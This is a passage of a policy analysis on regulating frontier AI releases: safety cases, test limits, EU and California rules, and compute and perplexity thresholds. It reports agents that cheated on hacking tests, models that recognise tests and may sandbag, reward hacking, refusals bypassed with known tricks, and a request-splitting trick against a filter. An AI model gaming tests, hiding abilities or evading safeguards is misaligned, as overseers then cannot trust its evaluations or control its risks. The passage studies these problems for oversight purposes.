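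Governments published fuller results for two models in 2024. In November, the US and British institutes reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get past the model's built-in refusals in most cases. In December, the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. In the American tests, it solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, and the best model it was compared with solved 35%. The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The results are useful for comparing models, but neither report judged whether a model was safe enough to release, and both models are far behind today's.

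Companies have reasons to be careful with access. A copy of Heron without its filter would be valuable to a thief or a corrupt tester, and details of how the filter works would help anyone trying to bypass it. Grey-box access can reveal trade secrets such as a model's size. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with expiring accounts, document rooms on company premises, and interfaces that allow deep tests without handing over the weights. Companies also have to spare staff to set up access, often just before a launch.

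### Abilities that testers miss

When a model fails a task, the tester learns only that it failed for them, with their tools, in the number of tries they made. Suppose Heron has a 2% chance of producing a working attack each time someone asks. A tester who asks ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no working attack. A criminal who asks a thousand times will almost certainly get several. Testers can reduce this problem with more time and computing, and grey-box access can help because the probabilities show how close the model came to succeeding.

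Scores can also overstate what a model can do. In the July tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, most of OpenAI's agents had found the answers by cheating, but someone who read only the score would have thought they had solved the exercises. The EU code asks companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that an outsider can see how the model got its score.

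A harder problem is that a model could recognize a test and hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model mentioned this so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment, because it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. These findings cover only suspicions the models put into words, so the true share could be higher.

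Testers can partly deal with models that recognise tests by making the test look more like ordinary work, reading the model's reasoning, or using white-box access to train the model on the task, which makes an ability harder to hide. These methods all take time and access, so a tester with black-box access and less than a week may be unable to tell a safe model from one that recognised the test.

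### Whether the safeguards hold

Testers check safeguards by taking the model as customers will get it and trying to reach the abilities they have already found. Under the EU code, the more a release decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it, including against people trying to break it. Larkfield's decision relies almost entirely on its filter, so by that standard the filter needs especially thorough testing.

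Suppose an outside team attacks the filter 300 times and fails every time. By a common statistical rule, after *n* independent failures one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 divided by *n*, or 1% in this case. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If Larkfield bans an account after five suspicious attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts. The filter's protection therefore depends on how well Larkfield monitors attempts and checks who can open an account.

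The 1% figure also holds only if the team attacked the filter in the ways that criminals would. If all 300 attempts asked for the flaw outright, they don't show how well the filter stops an attacker who uses the splitting trick.

### Building a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, who can use it and with which safeguards. The objective is the main claim, stated as an outcome, such as risk staying below a certain limit. The arguments break the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports each smaller claim. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise. A list of tests a company has run is not a safety case, because it does not explain why passing them makes the system safe enough.

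A developer can argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model would not use its abilities that way. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that a model is unable to cause serious harm, which suited the models of 2024. That argument is running out for hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI's models reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and the company began rewriting its safety rules. Larkfield can't use it either, because Heron finds unknown flaws, so its case has to rest on safeguards:

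| Part of the case | What Larkfield writes | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Customers use Heron through Larkfield's website and programming interface, with the filter on, for the next year. Larkfield does not publish the weights. | Will Larkfield add tools during the year? |
| Main claim | Heron does not raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on a water plant by more than a stated limit. | Who chose the limit, and why that one? |
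| Smaller claim 1 | The filter stops requests for flaws in plant software. Evidence: 300 failed attacks by an outside team. | Did the team try splitting the request? |
| Smaller claim 2 | Larkfield catches people who keep trying. Evidence: staged attacks in which monitors closed each account within five attempts. | Can the same person open another account? |
| Smaller claim 3 | Nobody can steal the weights and run Heron without the filter. Evidence: an outside security review. | Did the reviewers include a dishonest employee among the threats? |

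The main claim holds only if all three smaller claims do. When the government's testers find the splitting trick, only claim 1 fails. Larkfield might start checking whole conversations instead of single requests and then have the outside team attack again with split questions. The security review is still valid, so the second round can be shorter.

The stated limit is the weakest part of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No developer can show by trial that a system stays below this limit, because the rule that gave 1% for the filter would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to estimate the risk from a chain of other estimates, such as how many groups would try, how often the filter would fail and how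 often a plant's own staff would stop the attack. Each estimate is uncertain, and the errors multiply. Even if nobody believes the final number, a safety case can still show a reviewer which steps rest on judgment and which assumption matters most.

Critics say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of them caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption among the people involved that the aircraft was safe anyway. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The Nimrod case suggests that a regulator gains little from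 a safety case unless a reviewer actively looks for its flaws.

### OpenAI's safety cases and outside assessors

OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for its own decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

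OpenAI now moves a model through three stages: research in sealed computer environments, use by staff, and release to outsiders. Before each move, a safety review examines both the model and the safeguards around it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident of how the model will behave. It keeps frontier training off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environments. Once staff or customers have the model, its behaviour and the controls on the surrounding system matter more. If Larkfield had worked this way, it would have reviewed Heron before its engineers began using it in March.

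OpenAI makes all of these decisions itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 framework, the company's leaders could reject the advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does sometimes decide against a release, but outsiders can't check its decisions to approve one.

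That may start to change. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as well as discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This is far more than a week of sending requests to a finished model. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, writes the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims:

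- Training did not reward models for secretly working against the company.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These could serve as the smaller claims in a safety case that a model will not misuse its abilities, and the people testing them did not write the case. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

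Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for this kind of arrangement, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first assessments also focus on training and internal use, so they would not show whether a stranger can get past Heron's filter, which is what a release regulator would ask.

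### Europe's Model Report

European regulators get something close to a safety case for every new frontier model whose developer has signed the EU code. The developer must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report containing:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, and how the company intends it to behave, including which requests it should refuse;
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed;
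- the results of all relevant tests, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- the safeguards and their limitations, and the measures that protect the weights from theft;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

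A reviewer can cross-check much of the report. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests, for example, comparing the description of intended behaviour with the company's advertising and its list of planned tests. If Larkfield advertised Heron to security firms as a tool for finding flaws but left that out of its report, the AI Office could ask why. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner runs, judged that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

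The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its justification and any major changes in the risk landscape. Officials could therefore receive the full test results for a June 1 release about three weeks after customers got the model. They will usually have seen the company's general safety framework earlier, because the company must finalise it at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days.

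The code does not require the AI Office to respond before a model is released. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it may proceed only if it finds that they are. The European Commission's *General FAQ* said that during the first year of the rules, the AI Office would work closely with companies that signed the code so that their models could reach the market "without delay". Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order recalls and impose fines, according to the FAQ and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the terms of the Heron example, the EU requires the company to do an adequacy assessment and enables officials to check it, but the check can come after release.

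### How often the decision would be wrong

Even a good assessment makes mistakes, and the number depends on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, and one is too dangerous to release with its current safeguards. Suppose also that the assessment catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so only about 30% of its flags will be right. There is also a 20% chance that it misses the dangerous model.

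A flagged model therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, up from 5% before the test. That justifies a closer look but not a permanent refusal, since most flagged models are safe. For a model without a flag, the chance falls to just over 1%. With one dangerous model each year, the chance that at least one gets through over five years is about 67%.

The regulator can add a second test with the same accuracy. If it holds back only models that fail both tests, it stops fewer than one a year, and 77% of those decisions are right, but it misses the dangerous model 36% of the time. If it holds back any model that fails either test, it misses the dangerous one only 4% of the time, but it also holds back between three and four safe models a year. The stricter rule makes sense when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can correct a wrong approval later. For a model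 like Heron, which Larkfield can switch off, the regulator might let a model that fails only one test go to a few vetted customers while testers retest it.

These calculations assume that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If a model passes the first because it recognised the test, it may well recognise the second too, and the 4% would rise back towards 20%. A second team with different methods and deeper access would help more than the same team testing again.

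### When the model changes

A decision on Heron covers only the version the testers examined. Suppose that in September Larkfield gives the model a tool for running industrial control software, so that it can test its own ideas. The filter hasn't changed, but Heron can now try an attack, find out why it failed and correct it. The 300 failed attacks in the safety case were on a model that couldn't do that.

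Under the EU code, a company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Examples include new tools, further training, a serious incident with a similar model, or the arrival of better tests. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months, with some exceptions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer write a safety case that allows in advance for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, then write a new one when the model exceeds that allowance.

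The code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks than an earlier model that has already been assessed, and no known difference between the two could materially raise the risk. This reduces the burden of routine updates, but it relies on the company to notice any such difference.

Customers' changes are harder to catch. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Heron took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, so a customer would have to use more than 10^26 FLOP on further training, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Hardly any customer will do that, so adapted copies of Heron will almost never get their own assessment, and Larkfield's safety case has to cover what customers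 might turn the model into.

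## What does a training-compute notice tell a regulator, and what does it miss?

Officials can assess Heron only if they know that Larkfield is building it. To find out early, the European Union and, until January 2025, the United States used training compute to determine which models developers must report.

### Counting the operations

To estimate training compute, a company multiplies four quantities:

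*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training*

Over a whole training run, chips average well below their advertised speed because they wait for data and for one another, and some fail. If a company runs 20,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% of that speed for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than five times the European threshold and just over half the Californian one.

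The speed in the formula has to match the number format the chips use. Chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the company trained in 8-bit at 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and nothing else changed, the true total would be 1.09 × 10^26, just over California's threshold. If it entered the 16-bit speed instead, it would report half of that and appear exempt.

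An official who doubts the figure can check it using the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that, for each token (a word or part of a word) the model reads, training takes about six operations per active parameter (a number inside the model that takes part in the calculation). Training a model with 450 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two counts agree in this case.

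Regulators also have to decide which training to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text, then improve it by fine-tuning on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) noted that no standard method of counting existed and recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning then usually added about 1% to the total, and customers repeat it so often that nobody could keep the count up to date. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act instead counts the compute used for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data. California also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The broader count now works better because so much recent progress has come from work done after pre-training.

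### What a developer has to report

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. A company reserves the chips for a run this large well in advance, so it normally knows before training ends, and often before it begins, that the model will pass the threshold. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means the compute estimate and how the company reached it.

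A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. With its notice, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, for example that its training was so inefficient that it scores far below other models on public benchmarks. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, it rejects the claim and the model stays under the safety rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

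In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about current or planned training above 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and what their red-team tests had found. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. The 20,000 chips in the example would reach only a fifth of that speed, so neither duty would have applied to the company. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting rule.

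A notice mainly gives officials time. With 100,000 chips of the same kind, Larkfield would need about 99 days to train Heron. If it started in late November, it would finish around the start of March, when its engineers began using the model, and release it on June 1. A notice in November would give officials three months before internal use and six before release. They could reserve testers, find an expert on water-plant software, tell Larkfield that they will want a copy without the filter, and inspect its security before there are weights that could be stolen. From a year's notices they could also estimate how many models their testers will have to examine.

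Because training triggers the notice, the notice could cover a research model that the company never plans to sell, if the law covers such models. But officials could not learn from the notice that Heron would be good at finding flaws in water plants, and Larkfield wouldn't know that in November either.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for starting with compute, besides the ease of measuring and forecasting it. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can confirm the amount used without seeing the data or the model's design. Researchers have also found that models pre-trained with more compute predict text better, following regular patterns known as scaling laws, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid a threshold therefore usually gets a weaker model.

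Large runs are also expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the 90-day run above costs about $86 million. The rules therefore mostly affect the few organisations that can spend that much on one model, and start-ups that adapt other companies' models stay out of scope.

However, Heim and Koessler consider compute a crude measure of ability and an even cruder one of risk. They would use a threshold as a first filter, so that regulators learn about potentially dangerous models and so that companies put enough effort into studying them. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on test results. They accept that a regulator might require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as it can lift them when they prove unnecessary. A notice therefore supports testing Heron, but it would be a poor reason to approve or forbid its release.

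They also expected that regulators would have to adjust the thresholds, but could not say in which direction. Better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold, because a smaller run can then produce a dangerous model. A regulator might raise it if the models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips bring many small companies into scope.

### The same ability for less computing

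So far, the case for lowering the thresholds looks stronger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this need falls about sixfold a year. For an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP, the effect looks like this, with the same chips, utilisation and rental price as before:

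| Time since the first such model | Compute needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 FLOP | about 36,700 | about $159 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | about 6,100 | about $26 million |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,000 | about $4.4 million |

A model that just meets California's compute threshold could be matched a year later by one trained with a sixth of the compute, far below the threshold. After about 15 months, a model with the same ability would fall below the EU's threshold too. These estimates are rough, but even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would drop below the EU's threshold in about 25 months, which is still a short time for a statute.

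An old ability may do less harm by the time it takes little compute to train, because defenders will also have had it for two years. That delay helps protect software updated weekly, but does much less for a water plant that rarely replaces its control systems. The same progress also makes large runs more productive, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today is far more capable than one trained with 10^26 FLOP a year ago. A fixed threshold therefore covers increasingly capable models and misses a growing number with the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it.

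### Frontier models below California's line

In a rare disclosure on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan 2026). Many took considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

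This surprised people who follow the subject closely. In March 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks that some of them took less than 10^26. If informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't rely on public estimates to catch a company that fails to notify. Nesov also points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold.

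Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and later, with better methods, a second with 8 × 10^25 that is better at hacking. California requires a public report on the first as a new frontier model, but not on the second. If the company had trained only the second, it would not count as a frontier developer in California. New York's RAISE Act also defines frontier models by compute, as Lawfare notes, so the state's attorney general will face similar problems. A fixed threshold also rewards efficient training, because a company can avoid reporting by getting the same result with less compute.

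Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers (reported in Chinese by IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Companies do not often ask for a rule that they expect to affect them more than most of their rivals, which gives the proposal some credibility. Limiting it to large developers also addresses part of the worry about start-ups.

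McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic can't see other companies' training figures, so this must be an inference about OpenAI's models. A lower threshold might not have helped, since Arnold and Llerena traced the gap in American regulation to how the states define an incident. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the incident under the EU's Act, although The Next Web had doubted that the rules covered the main model.

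At sixfold annual growth, a threshold of 10^25 would help for only about 15 months. The threshold would need repeated updates, and the EU and California differ in who can make them. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can designate individual models below it. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions from 2027 and recommend changes, which only the legislature can adopt.

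The figures also affect proposals to police AI by monitoring data centres. backslashN worries that many plans for international agreements assume that only large, easily watched clusters can produce dangerous models. By the estimates in the table, a group could match last year's best abilities with about 6,000 chips, which would be much harder for an inspector to find than 37,000.

### Gains that the count leaves out

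A developer can also get more ability from a small training run through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Suppose a rival trains a student on 100 billion tokens of Heron's answers. At a rough rate of two operations per active parameter per token, a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would use about 10^23 FLOP to write them. Even a law that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data would add only that 10^23 FLOP to the student's total, and would leave out the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Heron. New York legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered students of a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million.

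ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. Besides distilling the leaders' models, followers can adopt methods the leaders have proved, buy similar training material or steal secrets. The compute reported in a follower's notice will therefore understate what its model can do.

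Reinforcement learning is harder to ignore, because it has changed how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By those estimates, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26 or more.

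European and Californian rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the notice may still come late. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and, after seeing the results, decides to add 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. By the time it knows the total will pass 10^25, most of the training is over. Counting every later improvement also leads to odd results. If a company starts with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 1.5 × 10^25 for each update, the third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. That version becomes the first "frontier model" under California's definition, even if it is hardly better than the one before it.

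A training-compute notice leaves out the compute spent when people use a model. Even at a 2% success rate, someone who asked Heron a thousand times for a working attack was almost certain to get one. If each attempt takes ten million tokens, a thousand attempts use about 10^22 FLOP, less than one five-thousandth of the 90-day run above. A user with enough money can thus get a rare result reliably without any change to the model. The cluster rule in Order 14110 came closer to covering this use, because a cluster can run models as well as train them. But officials learned who owned the machines, not what the owners were doing with them.

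A company might also split a run to stay below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In California, it could not do this by training a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, declaring it finished and then continuing for another 6 × 10^25, because the law adds later training to the original run. Splitting might work if the company trained two specialist models, each below the threshold, one to find flaws and the other to write code that exploits them, and connected them only in use. A company could also continue training from another developer's published weights, and officials would then have to find out how much compute that developer had used. Splitting probably matters less than the other gaps, because it takes effort and invites penalties, while a company that trains efficiently or distils a rival's model can stay below the threshold without trying to evade anything.

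### Tests of ability

A capability threshold, like the NSA's for hacking skill, would cover a model whether its abilities came from efficiency gains, distillation or reinforcement learning. But officials would get the score too late to prepare while the model is in training. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute as a first filter and testing afterwards, but this misses any model that never meets the compute threshold. A regulator would therefore need either a low threshold or cheap public benchmarks that every sizeable developer runs.

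Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a general score is easy to produce and hard to dispute, but a regulator can learn little from it about a particular danger. A model could improve at chemistry and software and still be useless to someone attacking a water plant.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure that developers can track during training. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8,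 and that skills in mathematics and hacking emerged as it fell.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not pass a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the conditions for passing the first limit should concern how well people can monitor a model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

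The proposal deals with the main weakness of compute as a measure. If a developer becomes six times more efficient and uses the same chips, its compute stays the same but its loss falls. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

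Mint's *Explained* sets out several problems with perplexity that Pachocki himself listed. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief has also made. A regulator might reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret collection of text. Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows how low it can go, and near that limit a small improvement may bring a large gain in ability.

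Pachocki also conceded that perplexity misses what happens after pre-training, and Kaplan's case against using it as a limit rests largely on that. A Chinese report of Kaplan's article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, includes figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower means better prediction) | Ability score |
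|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the limit had been set at a loss of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3, which was much more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their ability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan expects developers to game a limit, for instance by training a model that predicts ordinary prose badly but is excellent at code. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's tests fit this concern to some extent. On its automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, its small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and its much larger Fable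 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that models have become better at noticing tests, so the larger model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

Kaplan suggests a combination of measures instead of one limit: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Regulators would learn more from these measures than from a loss figure, but most of them require a finished model or people on site, so they could not replace an early notice.

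### Spending and revenue

A law can also pick out companies by size. California's stricter duties already apply only to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very high revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's first reading in *AI #179 Part 2*.

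Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Spending at this scale is hard to hide. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than 2% of that quarter's spending, and the rest pays for experiments, other models and service to customers. A spending threshold would cover Anthropic whether its next model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP or 3 × 10^25, and the company could not avoid the threshold by distilling models or splitting training runs.

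Revenue is a weaker guide, since a new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Neither measure would cover a small group that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars and publishes the weights. Lawmakers also have to decide who can change the thresholds. An early critic of the FRONTIER Act objected that the regulator could move them, and thezvi replied that no bill can address catastrophic risks while guaranteeing it will never restrict open models.

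Company accounts also do not show that a particular model is coming. Under a spending threshold, the rules would still have to require Larkfield separately to tell officials about Heron in November, and that requirement could apply to every substantial training run, including those well below 10^25 FLOP.

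## Can rules for companies replace approval of each release?

A law that covers companies based on their size can also regulate the company instead of the model. Governments supervise banks this way. Officials check whether a bank measures its risks properly and keeps enough capital, and the bank then makes loans without asking permission for each one. An AI regulator that worked this way would examine how Larkfield tests its models, guards its weights and makes decisions, but Larkfield would decide whether to release Heron.

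### Why regulate the developer?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest applying the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. They count between five and ten American firms at the frontier. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and he now works at OpenAI.

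They argue that training compute is a poor guide to ability, and Kaplan's disclosure has since strengthened that argument. They also argue that some dangers aren't specific to any one model. A spy can steal a company's training methods, or an employee can sabotage the systems that keep its models under control. A developer can also connect several models into something more capable than any of them.

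Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a problem that a law covering models has to address and a law covering the company avoids. A company could use a model above the compute threshold to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model with compute below the threshold. A law covering models has to specify whether the second model inherits the duties of the first, and whether a third does if the second helped to design it.

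The Hugging Face breach fits the argument for company-level rules, because a rule about how OpenAI runs its research could have covered it and a rule about releases could not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. A legislature could cover only the biggest spenders and still require them to get approval for every model, because the choice of which companies to cover is separate from the choice of who decides on a release. But the American laws that focus on companies have left release decisions to them.

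### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for relying on rules for companies without requiring approval of each release. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend making companies publish what they do and giving outsiders ways to check it, such as legal protection for independent evaluators, safe channels for employees who see a problem, and a system for reporting harm after release. They did not endorse any bill. They started from how little officials knew, since developers had no settled habit of publishing how they obtained their data, secured their models or tested them before release. A government that writes detailed rules without that information will probably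 write some bad ones, and early choices are hard to undo, which they illustrate with the history of the internet. They call their approach "trust but verify". It depends on the outside checks, because without them the government would have to rely on what companies report about themselves.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, as Larkfield has with Heron. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and this example assumes Larkfield is one of them.

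Larkfield must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute lists ten topics for it to cover, including how the company recognises a dangerous ability, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from its own staff's use of a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these topics. Larkfield can choose its own standards, provided it then follows them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

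The report due with each new frontier model, or substantially modified version, must give basic facts such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. The company may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

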